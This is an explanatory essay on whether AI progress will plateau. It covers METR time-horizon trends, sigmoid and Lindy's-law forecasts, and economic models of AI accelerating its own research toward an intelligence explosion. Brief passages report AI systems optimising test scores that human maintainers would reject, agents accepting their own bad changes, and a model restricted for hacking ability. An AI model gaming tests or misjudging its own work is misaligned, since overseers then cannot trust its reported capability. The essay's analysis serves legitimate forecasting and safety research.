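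The flat lines also left out much of the feedback that drove the growth. Each doubling of the total number of panels ever made has cut their price by roughly 20 percent, and cheaper panels attract more buyers. If yearly installations stay flat, each doubling takes longer than the last, so prices fall more slowly, which makes flat installations look reasonable. At the end of 2018 the world had about 500 GW of solar panels. At 100 GW a year, reaching 2,000 GW would have taken 15 years, but it took six.

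The forecasts also depended on assumptions about borrowing, because most of the cost of a solar farm comes before it sells any electricity. In 2020 the IEA revised its assumptions about financing costs, which raised its expectations considerably. A year later it raised its short-term forecast for wind and solar by another 25 percent, according to Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’*.

Solar growth has been uneven. In 2018 China cut its subsidies and world installations hardly rose, which looked like a plateau. Something similar may be happening now. Growth slowed to around 10 percent in 2025, and many analysts went into 2026 expecting installations to level off or fall slightly. The main reason was again China, which installs more than half of the world's new panels and stopped guaranteeing prices for new solar farms in June 2025. This could be another temporary slowdown or the real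 inflection point. Even if it is the latter, yearly installations are already more than six times the level at which the IEA predicted in 2018 that they would stop growing.

Scott Alexander's May 2026 essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the solar forecasts second place in a mock "hall of fame" for people who predicted too early that a trend would level off. Third place goes to the United Nations' fertility projections, which repeatedly showed birth rates leveling off in countries where they kept falling. Alexander acknowledges that South Korea's birth rate may have leveled off in 2025. Forecasters who predict a plateau every year will eventually be right, but their earlier forecasts were still wrong.

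### METR's time horizon

One paper about AI analysed data from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures the "time horizon" of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR pays specialists, mainly in software, to do each task against the clock and averages the times of those who succeed. For 29 percent of the tasks it has no valid measurement and uses an expert's estimate, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out. A model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

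p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the human time for the task, and β measures how quickly success drops off as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the value of t at which p is one half. METR also publishes a shorter 80 percent horizon, which is a quarter of h if β is 1.

The name is misleading in two ways. The hours measure how long tasks take people, and models usually finish several times faster. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

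METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's later *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the doubling time may have dropped to four months in 2024. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that new results METR published in November 2026 put it at about 3.6 months. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 raises the horizon's yearly growth from a little over threefold to about tenfold.

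| Model | Release | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

METR changed its set of tasks during this period, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The trend is more reliable than the individual numbers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, accounting for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

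The same proportional increase in the horizon can reflect different gains in ability, however. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So part of the rapid growth after GPT-4 required little gain in ability, but the growth since early 2025 is more impressive, because the horizon kept doubling at least as fast after the easy stretch had ended.

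### The sigmoid of February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data did not support exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid to the results for the 15 models that had each been the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The sigmoid had three adjustable numbers, one for its height and two for its timing. Its inflection point, where growth is fastest, fell on 6 June 2025, so on this curve growth was already slowing.

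The sigmoid missed the data by about 5 minutes on average, compared with about 18 minutes for METR's exponential. Ge and his co-authors acknowledge that the comparison is not quite fair. They fitted the sigmoid to make the errors in minutes as small as possible, while METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, which amounts to minimising percentage errors. GPT-2's horizon was a few seconds, so a curve can be wrong about it by a factor of ten and add almost nothing to the total error in minutes. The shape of the sigmoid therefore depends mostly on the eight models released after August 2024.

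METR had considered a logistic curve and rejected it, because the data showed no slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling. Ge and his co-authors agreed that data alone could not settle the matter, so they added a mechanism. They split a model's horizon into two parts:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

The base capability b comes from ordinary training on large amounts of text. The reasoning capability r comes from additional training to work through problems step by step, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 models in September 2024. For models without such training, r is zero. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes. Both b and r follow sigmoids over time, and the fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for b and 6 June 2026 for r.

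A product of several S-curves can look like one exponential, even though each curve levels off. While the curves are in their early phase, their growth rates add up. Each one that levels off lowers the total rate, and the product stops growing when the last one does. Ge and his co-authors proved this for any number of evenly spaced S-curves. On their account, reasoning had begun to drive progress just as base capability was levelling off, and progress would plateau unless another breakthrough arrived. They did not claim to know whether one would. They called continued exponential growth plausible and said they aimed to show how fragile such forecasts were.

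The simple sigmoid failed immediately. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, and the best models at that point, in June 2025, had horizons of around two hours, so the curve implied a ceiling of roughly four hours. METR had already estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December, as discussed in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon*, but the data behind the sigmoid stopped a month earlier. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, the date on the paper. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, all of it above the sigmoid's ceiling.

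The two-part model is harder to dismiss, because it matched METR's exponential until about July 2026. But it had reasoning already at its inflection point in June, so it allowed little more than one further doubling of the horizon. At METR's latest doubling time, the horizon nearly tripled between then and late November. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, the version for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, repeats the claim that the inflection point had passed.

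Even people who expected fast progress underestimated it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this guess was much too conservative. A working week is about 40 hours, so the November figure is at the upper edge of the range Cotra had considered likely.

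### When the test runs out of hard tasks

A test with too few hard tasks can also produce an apparent plateau. METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so it needs tasks that the model often fails. Its original set of 170 tasks contained only 14 that took people eight hours or more, and the enlarged set of 228 in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) contained 31. Human times are also more likely to be guessed rather than measured for long tasks than for short ones. Once a model solves most of the long tasks, a few lucky or unlucky attempts can move its estimated horizon by many hours, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

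*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November results, which use much longer tasks. Without them, a reader of the old chart might have thought the trend had ended, when the test's tasks were just too short to measure further progress.

The Epoch Capabilities Index suffers less from this problem. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, so harder tests can still measure progress after models master the easier ones. However, a point on the index has no meaning outside it. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning gained only 6 points a year. This fits the idea that reasoning became the main source of progress as gains in base capability slowed,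 but there is no sign that gains from reasoning are slowing.

| Model | Release | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 162 |

A line rising 14 points a year from o1-mini would have reached about 163 by late July 2026, and the best scores were still close to that. They barely changed between April and July, but each is uncertain by about 3 points either way, so the pause is weak evidence of a slowdown.

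The clearest change in the pace of AI progress so far was an acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the growth rate of Epoch's capabilities index rose by 90 percent in April 2024, and that of METR's time horizon by 40 percent in October 2024. A forecaster who fitted a smooth curve to earlier data would have missed this acceleration, just as many forecasters missed the growth of solar power.

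### A rule of thumb for a trend nobody understands

Because we can know that growth will end without knowing when, Alexander wants anyone who expects AI to stop short of a dangerous level to offer a model of the process, with figures for factors such as data centres and better algorithms. He argues that anyone who refuses to model it should fall back on "Lindy's law", the rule that a process will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

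He dates the current trend to 2019, so it was seven years old when he wrote. It will end within two years only if its total life is less than nine years, which would mean that more than 7/9 of it is already over. If we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life, the chance of that is 2/9, or 22 percent. The trend therefore has a 78 percent chance of lasting at least two more years and, by the same reasoning, a 50 percent chance of lasting at least another seven.

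The figure of 22 percent depends on a particular probability distribution, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. For a trend of age T, the chance of lasting at least s more years is

(T / (T + s))^a

Alexander's calculation uses a Pareto distribution with a = 1. The median remaining life is then seven years, but the average is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. His wording of the law suggests an average of seven years, which requires a = 2. That raises the chance that the trend ends within two years from 22 to 40 percent. Alexander also wonders what a Pareto distribution means for AI.

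The starting date matters just as much. With a = 1, the rule gives these answers for 2026:

| Starting point | Age in years | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, the image-recognition breakthrough | 14 | 13% |
| 2017, Alexander's date for GPT-1 | 9 | 18% |
| 2019, his date for the scaling era | 7 | 22% |
| 2024, the acceleration | 2 | 50% |

Alexander calls 2019 a somewhat arbitrary date. When he explains the law, he counts from the last time the trend changed shape, which for AI was 2024. By that standard, the chance of another change within two years is about even. That change could be a slowdown or another speed-up like the one in 2024, and the law does not distinguish between the two.

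The rule would have done badly in some earlier cases. World population had grown roughly hyperbolically since about 1700, so in 1960 the rule would have given that trend a 5 percent chance of ending within 15 years, and it did end. In 2001 clock speeds had been rising for 30 years, and the rule would have put the chance of an end by 2005 at 12 percent. These two cases don't refute the rule, since unlikely things happen and both trends are famous because they broke. Alexander's hall of fame is also selective, because it includes only slowdowns that people predicted too early. For population and clock speeds, though, specialists who understood the mechanism had better information than the rule uses, since demographers knew about falling fertility and Dennard knew about leakage.

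We also know something about the inputs to AI progress. Alexander reports that forecasters who study them think the current pace of scaling can continue for another few years, mainly by building more data centres. That is less than the seven years his rule gives. Companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, and if that doubled every year for seven years, it would reach tens of trillions, a large share of world output. Other inputs could keep progress going for longer, especially if AI is already speeding up its own research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found this at Anthropic. Lindy's law is a reasonable answer to someone who says only that all exponentials end, but looking at the inputs is a better way to forecast.

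### The sceptics' best answer

Sceptics have a stronger case when they question what the curves measure than when they guess where the curves will bend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models. For the best models of early September 2026, he extrapolated an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours. His central estimate for real work at OpenAI was about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter, and his estimate for Google was about 9 minutes, 177 times shorter. He also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

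The way models are trained may explain the gap. Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and works best when a computer can check the answer. Nearly all of METR's older tasks have automatic scoring, so they contain the kind of work that developers can most easily train models to do. METR has warned that its tasks are tidier than most jobs, and that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also cautions that the speed-up of 2024 may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify.

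METR's November update included some of these tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a promising research direction takes similar judgement. If models stay weak at it, recursive self-improvement could stall even as the time horizon for coding keeps doubling. This is the sort of argument Alexander asks for, with a specific obstacle and a reason the headline trend would not show it.

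Naam's comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Real work includes tasks that are badly specified or impossible, and no model can reach an 80 percent success rate on a set with too many of them.

Weak judgement would act as a limit only if models' judgement improved much more slowly than their coding, for a reason that lasts. METR's first results on these tasks can't settle whether that is the case, because they measure how well models perform in late 2026 but not how fast they are improving.

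## AI systems that speed up AI research: how strong the loop is now

An intelligence explosion depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, which needs both coding and judgement. A system could excel at law or medicine without speeding up the development of its successor. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) turned the question into something companies could measure. They ask whether AI progress could reach self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human staff or computing hardware. AI already helps with AI research, but that alone does not meet this condition. Even AI that could do all of the research might not meet it, if the difficulty of making discoveries grew faster than AI's ability to make them.

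### Building the model

The model starts with algorithmic efficiency, A. If a new training method lets a company train an equally capable AI with half the computing power, A doubles. By one simple measure, based on the effort needed to train an AI model as good as GPT-2, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

Suppose first that a fixed number of people do all the research. Each improvement may make the next one easier, because researchers can build on it, or harder, because it uses up an easy idea. An elasticity measures the net effect. It is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. Here the output is the speed of improvement, dA/dt, and the input is A, so the elasticity is the exponent r in the general growth equation. It is well below 1 in chips and farming, and studies of AI software also put it below 1 as long as AI does none of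 the research.

AI adds a second path. Better algorithms produce more capable models, and more capable models do more research. Elasticities multiply along a path, and the paths add up:

r = s + p × q

Here s is the direct effect of A on the speed of improvement, q is the effect of A on AI capability, and p is the effect of capability on the speed of improvement. The acceleration sustains itself if the direct effect and the path through AI add up to more than 1, and dies out if they add up to less. If s is 0.4, the path through AI has to contribute more than 0.6 to sustain the acceleration.

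Nobody can measure p directly, so Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors:

(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

The first factor, the return to research, is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. It is about 1, because A has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff of the leading companies and the computing power they use for experiments. The third factor comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling A adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For the product to exceed 1, each point must raise research productivity by more than about 15 percent. At 15 percent, doubling A also doubles research effort, which is just enough to offset the next doubling being twice as hard.

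Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 percent more productive.

The real gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time it was unclear whether AI tools made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded. Doubling A would then raise research effort by a little under half, and the loop would be too weak to sustain itself.

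### How far to trust the 9 percent

The fourfold figure comes from a survey, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only 4 percent per point. Engineers' work is also only one input to research, so making engineers faster speeds up research by less.

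But 9 percent is an average over more than a year of rapid change, and the gain per point is probably rising. If the first eight points raised productivity by only 20 percent in total, each of the last eight must have raised it by about 16 percent to reach a fourfold gain. That would put the most recent models roughly at the threshold.

The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates of that rate, which differ widely. The table shows the gain per index point that each estimate would require if research effort triples every year.

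| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Required gain per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

Under the last estimate, from 2026, a gain of 9 percent would be enough. But research effort may be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. No company publishes what it spends on running AI for research, so outsiders can't do the calculation accurately.

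The calculation is therefore weak evidence that self-sustaining acceleration has not begun, and no evidence that it is far away. Progress can be fast even if the condition is not met, because staff and computing power have each been tripling every year, and better models bring in money to pay for more of both.

### Diminishing returns

Walsh and Thorstad argued that improvements get harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, works out how much harder they would have to get to prevent an explosion. In a simple example, AI does all software research and the number of chips is fixed. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers AI runs twice as efficiently, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If each doubling in efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, the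 first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and growth keeps slowing. If each takes only 50 percent more papers than the last, they take 2 months, 1.5 months and just over one month, and the formula reaches infinity after eight months. The boundary between slowing and accelerating growth is where each doubling takes twice as many papers as the one before.

Economists express this as the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. An explosion needs a value above 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists several published estimates, including these:

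| Software | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Eth and Davidson's best guess was 1 to 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, a range with the threshold in the middle, because computing power grew throughout past research but wouldn't grow during an explosion on fixed hardware. The estimates also mostly measure research by the number of researchers, which ignores changes in how good those researchers are.

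A value below 1 would still allow a great deal of growth. Forethought calculates that with a value of 0.7, if the first doubling takes a month, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Starting from AI that could already do all AI research, software would improve about 30-fold in under a year. With a value of 3, the doublings after the first would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### Computing power for experiments

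A researcher with an idea for a better training method needs chips to test it. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out how well more thinking can replace more testing. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips, which measures how strongly companies shift from one to the other when their relative prices change. If it is above 1, enough AI systems doing research could make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, chips are a bottleneck, and extra researchers soon make hardly any difference. An explosion would then be possible only if ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved. But in that case a fixed human staff could start one without AI's help, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

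Whitfill and Wu collected staff numbers, wages and the cost of renting chips for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought far more of it for each researcher. From these data, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, well above 1.

But the AI models grew too, and a test on a small model may reveal little about a large one. So the two economists also counted nearly full-size experiments instead of raw computing power. The cost of each such experiment had risen faster than wages, and this version gave an elasticity of −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that thinking cannot replace experiments at all.

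The data are too thin to choose between the two answers. They consist of 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for research computing power, a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and year, which meant assuming that the number of full-size experiments stayed constant. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 and final training runs only 10 percent. A constant error in the ratio would not have changed the results, but a ratio that rose or fell over the decade could overturn them.

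The disagreement is mainly about whether small experiments are a good guide to large models. Eth and Davidson think they often are. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power, and better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for every experiment of a given size. Whitfill and Wu point out that these savings don't help with full-size experiments, because companies also use them to make their best models more powerful.

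The strongest evidence against an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. As Tadepalli reports, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of it was independent of scale. Most of the gain appeared only because computers were getting bigger. If this pattern always holds, progress would slow sharply once the hardware stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that companies had little reason to look for methods that got the most out of their existing computers, because they expected bigger ones every year. AI researchers confined to a fixed number of chips would have a strong reason to look for such methods.

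### Work that only people can do

Tasks that only people can do would limit how much AI can speed up AI research, much as the steps of a program that must run in sequence limit how much parallel processors can speed it up. But these tasks should become fewer as AI improves. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, modelled this process in October 2026.

Earlier models treat many weak researchers as equal to one strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The new model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work each chip does on those tasks. Both must improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research.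 Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks, so the number of AI workers does not grow.

For each kind of progress, Tadepalli calculates a return that must exceed 1:

efficiency return = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability return = shrinkage of human-only work / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

The parameter σ measures how easily one research task can stand in for another. The lower it is, the more the tasks only humans can do hold back the rest, and the faster those tasks have to be automated. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an efficiency return of 1.07. The capability return comes out at 3.45.

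Both conditions hold on these central estimates, but the first holds only narrowly. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, 49 percent of the draws led to an explosion. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the result depends on which ranges seemed reasonable. It is more useful as evidence of where the uncertainty lies. The four estimates of efficiency growth used in the calculation range from 9 percent a year to more than threefold. An explosion never happened in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but it happened in 85 percent of the fastest fifth.

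The estimate of the capability return is less certain than its size suggests. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its METR time horizon, and that research tasks vary in length roughly as METR's do. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon removes about 60 percent of the work that only people can do. The horizon doubled a little over four times between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, which would have removed about 98 percent of that work, but OpenAI's researchers still had much more to do than the remaining 2 percent. If the estimate is more than three times too high, human work is a tighter limit than efficiency.

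Tadepalli's model also leaves out computing power for experiments, so it cannot settle the question on which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ. It does not cover full automation either, because people in the model always keep some share of the work, however small.

### Data, and skills that are easy to check

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most apparent progress in algorithms has come from improving the training data, for example by filtering out bad text. A company can do that kind of cleaning only once. AI systems could help write practice tasks for reinforcement learning, but mainly for skills that a computer can score.

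Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues against a sudden explosion. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but argues that models become good only at what they can practise. The internet is full of working computer code, but for most other jobs it holds descriptions and advice rather than records of people doing the work, so training on it is like learning chess from commentary instead of games. Reed thinks simulated practice would not solve this, because nobody inside a data centre can know how customers, voters or rivals would react. AI researchers working in isolation would raise their test scores and mistake that for general ability. As an example, Reed cites a finding that the people who maintain the software used in SWE-bench, a programming test, would reject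 almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

AI might invent a way to learn new skills as quickly as people do. Reed argues that it would need a varied supply of real problems to test any such method. Cunningham and colleagues take the possibility more seriously, and suggest that a narrow system optimizing for test scores might find such an algorithm by accident.

Their model splits AI capability into a narrow kind, useful for improving algorithms, and a broad kind, useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow kind appears in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, so AI research could accelerate while most other skills improved slowly. For broad skills to accelerate too, better algorithms must keep improving them, and a lack of real-world data could weaken that effect.

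Reed's argument is persuasive about running a company or winning an election, but it is less reassuring about danger, because a limit on broad skills would not prevent harm from hacking. Hacking is easy to check, since an attempt to break into a computer system either works or fails. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted its Astra model because of early evidence that it might have "critical" hacking abilities.

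AI systems could also fail to get better at improving themselves. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on self-improving AI agents and observes that better agents do not necessarily get better at making further improvements. When an AI system judges its own changes, it can accept bad ones because its feedback is unreliable, and the errors can build up from one round to the next.

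### Growth spurts

Suppose that training a model has two stages, each of which takes half of the computing power, and that AI can improve only the second. If AI makes the second stage 10 times as efficient, the total computing power needed drops to 55 percent, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. At 100 times, it rises 1.98-fold. It can never quite double, because the first stage still needs as much computing power as before. Early on, the loop may be strong enough to sustain itself, and progress accelerates as it would at the start of an explosion, but then it stalls because AI cannot improve the first stage. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt.

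A spurt can also end because one part has little room left to improve. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Other parts of AI training have improved by factors of thousands and may have much further to go.

A stall could be temporary, since growth could resume as soon as AI learned to improve the first stage too. Someone who saw only the acceleration would probably overestimate how long it would last, and someone who saw only the stall might underestimate the growth that followed.

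### What AI does for AI research now

OpenAI has published two reports on its own use of AI. The first, *Research acceleration* (2026), appeared in September. Until June, AI agents worked fewer total hours than OpenAI's research staff. By mid-August they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for each human working day. This figure measures how long the agents ran, so a slow or confused agent would raise it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, instead describes it as three days of research output.

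OpenAI said people still chose priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and that very little of the agents' output went to high-level planning. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expected the work that is hardest to automate to become the main bottleneck, and computing power to become more important.

OpenAI's November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measured results more directly. In October, agents completed an estimated 46 percent of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that some researchers used as much as $23,000 a day.

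Success rates varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved checking training runs, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. This kind of unevenness produces growth spurts. The low score is surprising because Cunningham and colleagues had expected AI to help most where results are easy to check, and gave making models run faster as an example. Researchers may have given agents harder problems in that area. They also choose which tasks to give agents, so the 46 percent average is not the share of research that AI can do.

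Other evidence suggests that AI systems can work more independently. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, after fairly vague instructions. It also reports that, according to Anthropic, people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about research direction. If those decisions matter most, people could still be the bottleneck. To test this, Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its staff. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for Claude models from 2025.

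The results are worse when agents have to make a discovery. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing power. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' authors clearly rejected both results. A second model failed in much the same ways. Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew they were judging AI work, but the papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training.

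Agents do better when the goal is to improve a number. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally outperform people on optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours to work on them. The same models solve few complex debugging problems.

On this evidence, agents are much better at well-defined tasks than at answering open questions. The tests measure how capable AI was in 2026, but it would take a series of them to measure how quickly it is improving.

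AI researchers disagree about whether automating their work would lead to explosive growth. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies, who know more about the technology but also have a stronger incentive to believe in it. The sample probably leans towards concern, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and some of them had already published on self-improving AI.

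Four of the researchers described progress as moving from tasks of an hour or two to projects of 40 hours or more. On METR's tests, AI made most of that progress within about a year, yet people still direct the research. One professor expected companies by then to be trying to remove the humans "by all means".

OpenAI has also measured the effect of a deliberate restriction. After it moved Astra to more secure computers in August, the chips assigned to training and testing models of that class fell by 59 percent in a week. Work on other models rose enough to offset about 85 percent of the drop, so the restriction slowed one model while most of the computing power continued to produce research.

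### The damper nobody has named

Researchers had foreseen every damper in this section. Economists warned in 2017 that tasks resistant to automation could hold back growth driven by AI. In March 2025, when AI could do little research by itself, Eth and Davidson discussed diminishing returns, experiments and the time needed to train each new model. Nobody knows how strong each damper is. Before the Hanford reactor started up, the physicist John Wheeler similarly foresaw that fission products might absorb neutrons, but didn't know how strong the effect would be.

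An unforeseen limit would first appear as a shortfall, like the falling power at Hanford. In AI, a company's research effort would grow faster and faster while its algorithms improved no faster than before. Because months pass between a discovery and the model that uses it, the shortfall would have to last perhaps a year to be good evidence of a limit.

The known limits would leave other signs. If chips for experiments were scarce, untested ideas would pile up. If people were the bottleneck, AI agents would sit idle waiting for human decisions. A shortage of data would slow progress in some skills much more than in others. Diminishing returns are harder to recognise, but they should set in gradually, since each idea is only a little harder to find than the last. A sudden shortfall in progress with none of these signs would suggest an unforeseen limit. The same comparison could also reveal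 an unforeseen accelerator, if algorithms improved faster than the measured research effort could explain.

Nobody outside the companies can currently make that comparison. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 2.5-fold to 10-fold a year, so a limit that halved the rate could go unnoticed. Cunningham and colleagues have asked AI companies to publish their spending on researchers, experiments and AI labour, and the computing power used to train each model. OpenAI says companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, but its September report didn't include the spending or computing figures.

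## Which limits would delay an intelligence explosion and which would prevent it

Limits can act on different parts of the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Retraining models makes each round of improvement take longer, and each round gains less as new ideas get harder to find. Physical limits cap how capable AI can become, however many rounds there are. Of two limits that look equally strong at first, one may only delay an intelligence explosion while the other prevents it.

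### Why the length of each round matters

In the general growth equation, anything that grows faster than exponentially reaches infinity at a finite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative shows that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. Real AI systems improve in rounds, and the length of a round is called the generation time. If the generation time never changes, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability remains finite.

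Growth that never reaches infinity can still be extreme. If the equation has r = 2, k = 1, a starting level of 2 and time in years, continuous growth reaches infinity after six months. If the same improvements arrive only once a year, capability is 6 after one year, 42 after two, 1,806 after three, about 3.3 million after four and more than 10 trillion after five.

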